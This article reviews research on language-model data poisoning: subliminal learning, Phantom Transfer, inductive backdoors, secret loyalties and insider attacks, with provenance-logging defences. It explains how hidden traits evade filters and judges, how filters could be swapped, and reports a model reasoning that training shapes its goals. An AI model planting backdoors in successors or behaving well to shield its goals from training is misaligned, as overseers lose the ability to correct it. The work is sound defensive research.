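Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A system prompt shifts the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, in a fairly consistent direction. The researchers measured that direction by subtracting the average activations with a neutral prompt from the average with the trait prompt. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they added it to a model with no trait prompt, students of that model acquired the trait. Preferences for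 raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't transfer, and adding the directions for those animals had no effect on the model's stated favourite either.

One list of numbers carries very little of this signal. In their MIT lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that a list written under the owl prompt is typically slightly more probable with that prompt than without it. Training on the list therefore shifts the student slightly towards behaving as if it had the prompt. Over thousands of lists, these small shifts in the same direction add up.

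### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

In the original study, the owl preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a Chinese model family. Cloud told VentureBeat that using different base models for teacher and student might be enough to prevent the effect. (A base model is the model before fine-tuning.)

Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training history is public. They counted a student as a success only if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

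| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can cross between different models, but it becomes much weaker. The medians leave out the failed runs, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. There were exceptions, including one pair with different starting weights and data order that showed a rise of 61 points. Cloud's advice greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

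Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, identified which shared parts matter in a much simpler network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student learned only to match some of the teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. The student could then recognise digits it had never seen, even if its inner layers had started from different random weights. The student failed completely if its final layer, which classifies the digit, was incompatible with the teacher's. Language models are far more complicated, so this result may help explain the mechanism but doesn't provide a rule for choosing generators.

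### The 2026 dispute over how fragile the effect is

The effect varies a lot between models and traits. Van der Weijden's team reproduced it in Qwen and in Google's Gemma, but found almost nothing in Ministral. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Other students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through eight further kinds of data. When the data was summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but one for giraffes never did.

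*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a quirk of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In these experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, and in 0.9 percent under a different one.

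Nief and colleagues take this as evidence that the channel is unreliable. It also makes checking a model harder for developers, because a test with the wrong system prompt would have missed the preference for wolves.

The claim about LoRA didn't hold up well. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that different ranks need different learning rates (the size of each training step). When the rate was tuned for each rank, the peak at middling ranks disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred most. A student of a teacher that favored cats named cats 87 percent of the time with a rank-1 add-on and 3 percent with full training. Feng's team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87 percent is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

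More data also strengthened the effect, and with far more data, full training transferred the preference too. Tang and colleagues likewise saw transfer with full training in a small model. LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't required for it. Adding penalties that keep a student close to its original weights made transfer stronger, even though such penalties sound like a safeguard.

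Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested, such as a harmless love of owls, were simple. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more worrying ones. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which works like a backdoor with names as the trigger. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with it. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of harmless teachers.

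In both tests, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. Dubiński's team also transferred a version of the French backdoor through text alone, but using 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The experiments show that a generator's backdoor can pass through harmless-looking data, at least partly, under favourable conditions.

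### Checking the generator as well as the text

A developer who inspects only the files may be unable to tell numbers generated by a misaligned model from those generated by a neutral one, because both can look equally random. Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Live Science, conclude that safety checks may have to cover "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour. For synthetic data, this means knowing which model generated the text and what state it was in, including its fine-tuning and system prompt.

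Keeping the teacher's words out of the dataset isn't enough either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own text while a misaligned teacher only scored the probability of each token. The students still became misaligned, and more strongly than students trained on the teacher's own answers.

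Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, although attackers can also exploit the effect. An accident could happen if a team fine-tunes a model for an experiment, somebody else uses that model to write training data because it is good at code, and nobody remembers the experiment.

Audited generation is a way to prevent this. The developer produces synthetic data under a record that other people can check. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests adding data generated midway through training only if someone has tracked and vetted its provenance. For synthetic data, such a record could work like this:

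1. **Fix the generator.** The developer freezes the model and hashes everything that affects its output: the weights, any LoRA add-on, the system prompt and the software that runs it. A hash of the weights alone would not distinguish the owl teacher from a clean model.
2. **Record its ancestry.** The record names the base model, each later round of training and the datasets used. If another model wrote one of those datasets, the record points to that model's ancestry as well. It also states whether the student comes from the same base model.
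3. **Sign the inputs.** The people who write the prompts and the seed data (examples that the generator imitates or builds on) sign them before generation starts.
4. **Log the settings and every sample.** The log includes the samples that the developer throws away, with the reason for each. Where the software uses random numbers, they come from a starting value, or seed, that a reviewer supplies after step 3. Otherwise, whoever runs the generator could keep trying seeds until it happened to write a solution with a security hole.
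5. **Use a separate grader.** A model from a different family scores the samples, and it has its own hash and ancestry record.
6. **Re-run a random sample.** Someone outside the team loads the same generator, repeats part of the work and compares the results.

Discarded samples matter because choosing what to keep can itself pass on a trait. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which selects pairs of answers from an existing dataset that a model scores as more fitting under a certain system prompt. A student model trained on those pairs takes on the behaviour in the prompt. A biased grader could have a similar effect by accident. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can pass on hidden traits. If the rejected samples are kept, a reviewer can run a different grader on all of them and see whether it would have made similar choices.

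### A record for one batch

Suppose the lab from the earlier examples stops buying programming problems and generates ten thousand itself. Its record might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Generator | Weights and add-on: hash 7c1e…a90b. System prompt: full text and hash. Software version and chip type |
| Ancestry | Base model B3, also the student's base. Fine-tuned in June on datasets 88 and 91. An older model, B2, wrote dataset 91 |
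| Inputs | 2,500 prompts and 40 example problems, signed by the two engineers who wrote them |
| Settings | Six answers per prompt, temperature 0.8, reviewer's seed |
| Samples generated | 15,000 |
| Discarded before grading | 1,200 badly formatted, 2,300 with code that failed its tests, 900 near-duplicates |
| Grader | Model from another family, with its own hash and ancestry. Scored 10,600 samples and rejected 600 |
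| Kept | 10,000 samples, listed in a signed manifest |
| Re-run | 1,400 of the kept samples. 1,322 identical, 78 different |

(Temperature controls how often the generator picks less likely tokens.)

The ancestry entry should worry a reviewer most because the generator and student share a base model, which is when subliminal learning is strongest. The lab could switch to a generator from another model family or test the June fine-tune for unwanted behaviour before using the batch. The reviewer also has to look up B2, because a fault in that model could have reached the generator through dataset 91.

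### When a re-run gives different text

The 78 mismatches don't necessarily mean that anyone tampered with the data. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can slightly change the answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of such values, and the order can vary with the chip, the software version and how many other requests the machine is handling.

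Usually this makes no difference to the text. To choose a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the model's probabilities. Suppose the generator is writing a comparison in a program and gives "<" a probability of 0.6000 and "<=" a probability of 0.4000. The software writes "<" if the draw is below 0.6000. In the re-run, rounding lowers that threshold to 0.5999. The same draw produces a different token only if it falls between 0.5999 and 0.6000. The re-run then writes "<=" instead of "<", and the rest of the program may also change.

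The reviewer can use this to sort innocent mismatches from suspicious ones. Since the seed is on record, the reviewer knows every draw. They feed the recorded solution back into the generator and check whether each draw should have produced the token in the file. Because the generator always continues from the recorded text, one early rounding difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. A mismatch where the draw fell very close to a boundary is probably rounding. If the file contains "<=" where the draw was 0.30, rounding can't explain it, so someone has edited the text or used a different model or setting.

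The re-run covers as many solutions as experts would have to read after a breach at a supplier, but a computer does the work, at roughly 14 percent of the cost of generating the kept samples. The check finds text that the generator didn't write, so nobody has to recognise a planted security hole. For an important batch, the lab could check all 10,000 solutions.

If the reviewer has lost the seed or can't match the software, they can still measure the probability that the generator assigns to each recorded solution, though this is weaker evidence. A solution from a very different source will often contain many tokens with very low probability under the generator, but a careful edit to one token would probably go unnoticed.

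### What the record cannot show

A successful re-run shows that the recorded generator produced the batch from the recorded inputs, but it is no evidence that the generator was sound. Re-running the owl teacher, for example, would exactly reproduce the numbers that carry its preference for owls.

In that case the record would still help, since anyone could read the system prompt. It would help less if the trait came from fine-tuning, because the reviewer would see only a hash and the names of some datasets. And if an attacker had poisoned one of the generator's ancestors several models back, every entry might look normal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that standard auditing of the generated data would miss the signal too. But it found traces of some teachers' traits in the gradients (the weight changes the data would cause in training), which might one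 day give auditors a test.

The ancestry record is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If the lab learns that B2 had a backdoor, it can list every dataset that B2 or its descendants generated and every model trained on those datasets. Without the record, the lab would have to suspect all of its synthetic data.

Many developers generate data with a model that they can reach only through another company's interface. They can't hash the weights, and the provider might change the system prompt, the safety training or the whole model without changing the version name. A developer can send the same test prompts every day and look for shifts in the answers. This should catch a large change but could miss a small one, given how closely the panda teacher's numbers resembled ordinary ones.

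Re-runs also become impossible when the provider withdraws a service. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the original study's main experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 models that Cloud's team had used, so they had to use open-weight models instead. A lab that relied on such a service for its training data would still have its own logs of prompts and answers, but couldn't check them against the generator.

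A developer that generates synthetic data with its own model can inspect that model thoroughly, but the model may share a base with the student. Another company's model probably doesn't, so hidden traits should transfer weakly, but the developer knows almost nothing about how that company trained it. An open-weight model from a different family is often the best compromise. The developer can hash it, keep it indefinitely and re-run it, although it still has to trust the publisher's account of the training.

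None of this helps if the generator's faults are visible in the text. Any student trained on insecure code will learn to write insecure code, whichever model family the generator comes from, so the lab has to test the code.

### Is generated data safer than real data?

The March 2026 guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners advises organisations to favour real data over generated data. One good reason is that a single generator may write millions of documents, so one fault can affect all of them, whereas real documents have many authors, who make different mistakes. Synthetic data also inherits the faults in the data its generator trained on and adds the generator's own traits.

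The case for synthetic data is that the developer controls how it is made. A lab that runs the generator on its own machines can reproduce any sample, trace it to a signed prompt and regenerate the whole batch if it finds a problem. Nobody can repeat the process that produced a web page, or be certain that a paid expert wrote an answer without a chatbot. Generation can also remove some attacks. In Graf and colleagues' tests, having a model rewrite the data removed nearly all the planted gibberish.

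The guidance is right for an organisation that buys synthetic data or generates it through an interface it can't inspect, because such data has all the uncertainty of its sources plus that of an unknown model. It fits much less well for a lab that keeps full records and uses a generator from a different model family from the student model's. That lab can check far more about its synthetic data than about anything it takes from the web.

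## Phantom Transfer and the limits of inspecting the data

Using a generator from a different model family protects a developer only if hidden traits transfer poorly between families, as the preference for owls did. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) changed the method and transferred preferences from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of the effect survived nearly every attempt to clean the data, even though the defenders had more information about the attack than a real developer would have.

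### Ordinary answers with a hidden preference

The researchers chose Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets. For each one, a teacher model favourable to the target gave short answers to thousands of everyday questions. When asked for the capital of Spain, for example, it answered "Madrid". The researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target or anything obviously connected with it, and fine-tuned four student models on the rest. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2.

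Phantom Transfer measured the effect by asking each student model about 50 questions, such as its favourite religion, and counting the answers that named the target. Students trained on poisoned data named it 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.25 percent for students trained on clean data. The rate varied widely by target. When trained on data written by Gemma, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 84 percent of its answers when Reagan was the target, but Stalin in only 16 percent when Stalin was.

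Draganov's team also planted a backdoor triggered by a subject. The student models' answers favoured Catholicism more strongly when the question mentioned Reagan, although neither was named in the training data. A backdoor that used Catholicism to trigger a preference for Reagan worked much less well.

### What the defences removed

One defence looked for words that were unusually common in the dataset. A stronger version compared the poisoned dataset with a clean one made in the same way. Another defence used a model as a judge, first to guess an attacker's possible aim from a sample of the data and then to check every example for it. In the stronger version, the judge's instructions named the target, explained how the researchers had made the data, and listed direct and indirect hints to look for. A further defence used a model to paraphrase every answer.

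| Treatment of the poisoned data | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| 10 percent deleted at random (control) | 55.7% |
| Word filter | 51.6% |
| Word filter with a clean dataset for comparison | 52.8% |
| Judge | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 47.7% |
| Every answer rewritten | 35.9% |

Each figure is an average over 16 training runs, one for each student-target pair. About 86 percent of the effect remained after the fully informed judge's pass, and 64 percent after the rewriting.

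The informed judge removed at most 5.8 percent of any poisoned dataset. The ordinary judge flagged a larger share of a clean dataset (7.8 percent) than of the poisoned examples (at most 1.2 percent). The word filters, set to flag about 5 percent of clean data, flagged between 4.1 and 5.4 percent of the poisoned data, which is no better than picking examples at random.

The abstract's total of eleven defences seems to include the random deletion. Four of the others search for outliers in the values a model computes from each example. With these four in place, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30 to 82 percent of its answers.

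The last defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three preferences survived at 34 to 56 percent. It was right 40 percent of the time when classifying examples as clean or as coming from one of the four poisoned sets, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The poisoned data therefore differs from clean data in ways that software can partly learn. But training such a classifier requires labelled examples of the attack, so a developer could do it only after learning about the attack.

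### Why reading the examples finds so little

Suppose a neutral model uses the word "steadfast" in 100 of 10,000 answers, and a model with a hidden preference uses it in 130. About 100 of those 130 answers would have contained the word anyway, so none of them is suspicious by itself. A filter could delete all 130, but the data might be slightly biased in hundreds of other ways. The judge can miss these small biases because it assesses one example at a time, but they add up when the student trains on all the examples.

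The signal is probably subtler than individual words, because it partly survived rewriting. Draganov and colleagues hypothesize that different models learn similar associations from human text, linking certain wording and framing to each target. A student model could then pick up the preference from text written by a model from another family. In a post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they write that even when they know the target, they can't point to a place in the data and say "look at that poison right there".

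Readers of an earlier post had noticed that the pro-Stalin data was full of phrases like "forging ahead", but the effect survived when the informed judge removed anything it could connect with the target. A few revealing answers that slipped through are therefore unlikely to explain it. The researchers also made datasets by adding a direction for the preference to the teacher's activations. Many of those answers expressed the preference openly, yet they usually transferred it less well than the subtle ones did. Draganov's team found this confusing, and it doesn't fit easily with Blank and colleagues' explanation of the owl experiments.

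### Triggers that never appear in the data

Filters also struggle when a model generalises from its training examples to something they don't contain. In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the data, because the model infers both. The term comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from that paper, one that gives a model the persona of Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. The informed judge caught every poisoned example in both. The word filter caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset but none in the dishes dataset, even with a clean dataset for comparison.

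The judge's success depended on its instructions. A person who already knows what a set of harmless facts adds up to can recognise each fact as part of the pattern, but a developer checking a new dataset doesn't know which pattern to look for.

Other experiments confirm that a list of forbidden trigger words isn't enough. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts containing phrases such as "POTUS Joe", then activated the backdoor with "Joe Biden", a name that never appeared in the training data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a coding model that inserts security holes when clues suggest that it is working alongside other AI agents. Its training data excluded five kinds of clue, but when given those clues, it still inserted holes 97.6 percent of the time according to one automated check and 66 percent according to another. A model trained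 on a narrower range of clues inserted holes 18.5 percent of the time according to the first check, though it also had less training data.

Poisoned text can look very strange even when it contains neither the trigger nor the response it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. They taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text, and the poison made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. But the poison was mostly incoherent, and an ordinary quality filter classified every piece as low quality. Phantom Transfer is hard to filter because its examples are also good answers.

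### How far the result reaches

The attacker needs to write a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. A supplier or someone who controls a generator could realistically do this, but a person posting comments on websites could not. In the main experiments, all the training examples came from the biased teacher.

Clean data weakens the effect. In one test, a dataset that was half clean produced no effect. According to the researchers' post, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their gibberish backdoor. A good explanation, from a reader of the post, is that any ordinary answer can counteract a general preference but not a rare trigger. This also fits the Reagan backdoor, which worked in a dataset that was half clean.

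An attacker can't choose just any target, although Draganov and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack works whatever the target is. In their own test on 30 public figures, only 11 gained 10 percentage points or more in the largest Gemma model, which has 27 billion parameters. Marie Curie gained 46 points in that model, while George Orwell, Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso gained nothing in any of the three model sizes. In the smallest model, only six of the 30 gained 10 points or more, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

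A developer might also notice that the poisoned students scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 percent after training on Gemma's clean answers, but only 23 to 36 percent, depending on the target, after training on Gemma's poisoned answers. The defence results in the table all come from data written by Gemma. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers lowered the score much less, from 70 percent with clean data to between 56 and 63 percent, so an attacker with a better teacher could probably avoid most of the loss.

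Draganov's team planted preferences and, in a smaller test, claims about the model itself, such as that it is conscious. They didn't try to make models write insecure code, and they list reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, among the methods they didn't test. Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command that did survive reinforcement learning. In their largest agent, the backdoor worked about as well after the last stage of clean post-training as after the first. But the documents that planted it stated the rule openly, so a judge looking for instructions to download and run a script could have found them. Draganov's data is much harder to detect, but the behaviours planted with it so far are much less dangerous.

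### Testing the trained model instead

If the data looks clean, a developer can train a model on it and examine the result. Draganov and colleagues asked student models with the pro-Reagan preference simple questions, such as where their loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 assess the replies. GPT-5 judged that something was wrong in every assessment of these models, compared with 30 percent of assessments of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could barely tell the poisoned models from the clean one.

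The Reagan backdoor was much harder to find. When asked the same questions, the backdoored GPT-4.1 seemed suspicious in 20 percent of assessments, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10 percent and OLMo 2 in none, compared with 10 percent for a clean model. Gemma 3 seemed suspicious in 80 percent, but GPT-5 never identified the problem as a backdoor, even from Gemma 3's answers to these questions.

Hughes and colleagues tested this approach more broadly by building about 800 backdoored models. They assumed that the investigator has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data. Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never found the planted one, and found general jailbreaks instead. Trying candidate words one at a time and ranking them by how often they set off the behaviour found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

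That success is less impressive because the researchers had added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. An investigator could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs, and a trigger can also be a whole phrase or a subject. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could warn a developer who hasn't found the trigger.

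Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting backdoor success rates from at least 95 percent to under 1 percent with little loss of quality. The triggers were typos, repeated words, and fixed phrases or patterns, which are much simpler than a trigger that covers any mention of a particular president.

The gradient test in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* can be run before training, but it found traces only where the researchers had biased the teacher by changing its activations, whereas Phantom Transfer's teachers got their preferences from a system prompt. The auditor must also already suspect a particular direction to compare the gradients with.

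### Most attackers are cruder

The case for filters is that few attackers need anything this subtle, and filters do well against ordinary attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that the word filter and the judge each caught every example of a standard backdoor that used the odd word "BadMagick". They also recreated two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies, such as the name of a flower. A judge given a description of the code removed all 1,035 poisoned examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

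Known attempts to poison real systems have also been crude. Ordinary quality filters removed most of the Poison Fountain documents, for example. A developer who stopped filtering because of Phantom Transfer would let all of this poisoned data into training.

However, known attacks are a biased sample, since developers are much less likely to discover subtle ones. Phantom Transfer is also fairly cheap, as the whole study cost several thousand dollars, and its code and four poisoned datasets are public. An attacker's main difficulty would be getting a developer to accept enough of the poisoned data.

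### Deciding whether to admit a dataset

Suppose a supplier offers a lab ten thousand general questions with model-written answers. If a filter finds malicious examples, the lab has good reason to reject the batch, but a clean result shows only that the batch contains nothing the filter can detect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat data auditing as one of four layers of defence, alongside securing the developer's systems, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four underdeveloped.

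The lab should therefore ask for the generation record first. In Phantom Transfer, the teacher's system prompt openly stated the teacher's love of Catholicism, so anyone who read it would have quickly found the preference that the judge couldn't detect in thousands of answers. A dishonest supplier would leave the prompt out of the record, but re-running the generation from that record should then expose a mismatch with the supplied data.

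The lab can also fine-tune a spare model on the batch alone and compare it with one trained on similar data that it trusts. Any hidden preference should be strongest in this trial because no clean data dilutes it. Draganov's team needed only about an hour on one processor to fine-tune each open model. The lab should use a fairly large model, because a small one may not pick up the preference, and should run ordinary capability tests as well as ask the model direct questions. A bad result is reason enough to reject the batch, but a good result is weaker evidence that the batch is safe, since a backdoor like the one triggered by Reagan could easily pass.

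If the supplier can't provide a record, the lab could limit the batch to a small share of its fine-tuning data. This should weaken a general preference but gives little protection against a rare trigger. For a model that will write code or run commands on other people's computers, the lab would do better to refuse the batch.

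## Internal data and the proposal to record everything

A lab can refuse a supplier's batch, but it has to train on some of its own data, which it usually trusts most. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this trust is deserved. They think AI companies probably vet post-training datasets less rigorously than pre-training data, because the companies know that strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from insiders.

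Checking data on delivery doesn't protect it afterwards. Suppose the ten thousand programming problems arrive from the supplier on Wednesday and pass every test. On Thursday, an employee with write access replaces twenty of the solutions. Comparing the files with the supplier's signed manifest again would expose the change. But if the lab reformats all the files on Friday, none of them will match the manifest, and the comparison will no longer show which twenty were replaced.

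### Who can change a developer's own data

Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely. The insiders they consider include people recruited by a foreign intelligence service, people with political motives and people with a grudge. Junior researchers work directly with the data and the training code, and their activity attracts less attention than an executive's. Executives are harder to restrain, since they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore advises developers to apply "zero-trust" rules to the training pipeline, under which no one's position entitles them to access, not even an executive's.

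Users can also influence internal data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who gets a chatbot to give bad answers and then gives those answers a thumbs-up. If the lab trains on user ratings, it will reinforce the bad answers, although the attacker never entered its systems. Ratings from anonymous users deserve about as much trust as comments on a public website, even though the lab collected them itself.

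### Secret loyalties

An insider could plant an ordinary backdoor, but Banerjee and Aarne, like Tom Davidson of Forethought, worry more about secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. According to the paper, people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and audits that only question the model don't detect them.

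Davidson expects the danger to become catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. A loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successor, which could do the same to the next one. He describes three attacks:

| Attack | What the model does | How it could lead to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty without a password | Pursues the principal's goal all the time | It plants the same loyalty in later models |
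| Loyalty with a password | Pursues the goal only after seeing the password | An insider puts the password in the lab's code, and copies of the model pass it to one another |
| Password that removes the safety rules | Obeys any instructions that follow the password | An insider orders the model to help plant a loyalty in a later model |

Davidson finds the password that removes safety rules much less worrying than the loyalties, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. An attacker could also use it on the AI systems that monitor for attacks, so that they don't report anything.

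### A record of every change

Banerjee and Aarne propose storage and logs that would make it hard to change a dataset without leaving a trace. For the programming problems, a lab could combine their measures like this:

1. The lab copies the accepted delivery to write-once storage, which lets people add files but not overwrite or delete them. It keeps further copies in other cities.
2. Every program that processes the data, for example to remove duplicates, writes a new version and leaves the old one in place.
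3. For each of these steps, software adds an entry to a transformation log. The entry contains the hashes of the input, the program and the output, the number of problems removed or added, and the name of the person who started it.
4. Anyone who wants to edit the data by hand needs a second person's approval.
5. Every week, a separate program hashes all the stored files again and compares the results with the log and the other copies.
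6. Before training starts, the training software checks each file against the log and rejects any file that has no entry.

The log makes it possible to account for every problem:

problems in the final dataset = problems delivered − problems removed + problems added

If the lab removes 300 duplicates and 200 solutions that fail their tests, and adds nothing, 9,500 problems should remain. If the training software finds 9,520, someone has added 20 without a record. An attacker who replaced 20 solutions would leave the total unchanged, but the file would no longer match its hash in the log.

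An insider could also tamper with the program that removes duplicates so that it rewrites twenty solutions. The log would then contain the correct hash of a poisoned file. But the lab still has the original delivery, so a colleague can run the approved version of the program on it and compare the two outputs. Removing duplicates, unlike generating text with a model, normally gives the same result each time, so any difference would need an explanation.

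All this depends on the log, so the log has to be on a system that the staff and AI agents who edit the data cannot alter. *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) lists the ability to forge commit histories, the records of who changed which code, among the skills that would help a secretly loyal model hide its activity.

Approval by a second person also has limits, because the reviewer can see that a colleague wants to replace twenty solutions but may not recognise the security hole in them. If the reviewer misses it, the poisoned solutions enter the dataset with a complete and accurate record. Approval by an AI agent may add even less, because a reviewer that is a copy of the model that made the edit also has any backdoor in that model.

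The record would still identify the insider if somebody later found one of the bad solutions. An insider who knows this may decide the risk of getting caught is too high.

### Protecting the filters

An insider who can't change the data might change the filter that inspects it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two ways to do this. In a swap attack, the insider replaces the filter with a worse one. In a degradation attack, the insider interferes with the filter's development, for instance by poisoning the examples it learns from. Either way, the lab's filter would let poisoned text from the web through.

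Banerjee and Aarne recommend defending against both attacks by requiring several people to approve any update to a filter, keeping a tamper-proof log of the updates, and regularly testing the filter with planted samples it should catch. Suppose a filter normally catches 99 percent of poisoned samples and an insider lowers this to 90 percent. Out of 200 planted samples, the normal filter would miss about two on average and the weakened one about 20, so the lab would probably notice the change.

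A more careful insider would make the filter ignore only one kind of text, such as code that contains a particular comment. The filter would still catch the planted samples unless one happened to contain that comment. The lab also has to keep the samples secret from the people who build the filter, since a tampered filter could recognise them. And it has to delete any samples that get through, or the test would poison the dataset.

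Banerjee and Aarne would also split the work between teams, with one detecting spam, for example, and another looking for hidden messages. No single employee could then tell an attacker how to get past the whole system. They concede that this slows the work down, may produce worse filters and gives a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system. The benefit is also uncertain, since revising planted comments against published filters made no significant difference in Graf and colleagues' tests.

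### AI agents as a source of internal data

Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. An agent that had picked up unwanted goals in training might try to pass them on by tampering with its successor's training data. They thought the models available at the time probably weren't capable enough to do this, but expected that to change soon. AI companies want their models to automate AI research, which would give such an agent many opportunities to tamper with the data.

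A model can also influence training without modifying any files. In reinforcement learning, its own output serves as training data, so a model that understood this could choose its output to influence what it learns.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that its answers might be used to train it, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for deception, found this reasoning in transcripts from routine tests. Nobody had prompted the model to think about this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

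GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and it didn't tamper with any data. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training so that training wouldn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3 probably learned to reason this way during reinforcement learning, as an extension of reasoning about how to earn rewards.

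Hashes and logs can't detect this kind of influence. A model that behaves well in order to keep its goals produces ordinary good answers, and the lab's software would log them correctly. The warning sign appears in the model's written reasoning, so Højmark and Newman want people to search for it throughout training rather than test only the finished model. A lab can do this only if it keeps the reasoning transcripts as well as the final answers.

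### Plans A, B and C

Davidson sorts a company's defences into three plans:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the finished model for hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops anyone swapping a deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the model the lab tested with a copy fine-tuned to be loyal to them, without poisoning any data. Careful checks on training data are of little use against this. To prevent it, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that labs regularly compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved version, and let nobody deploy a model alone.

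Plan B closes that route, but an insider can still slip extra data into training, and the lab has only the finished model to examine. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. He is particularly concerned about passwords, because an attacker can choose any password. He wants researchers to test whether training ten of the lab's own passwords into the model and then training them out also removes the attacker's.

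Plan A gives the lab more options. The lab can filter the data before training, or save everything and use it to decide what to test in the finished model. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, since AI could do much of the engineering. He thinks Plan B is most likely if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, but acceptable only while a company is setting up Plan A.

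These are judgements in what Davidson calls a rough research note, not experimental results. Existing evidence supports his doubts about Plan B, since Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably uncovers every backdoor in a finished model. But having all the data doesn't guarantee success either, since the fully informed judge failed against Phantom Transfer.

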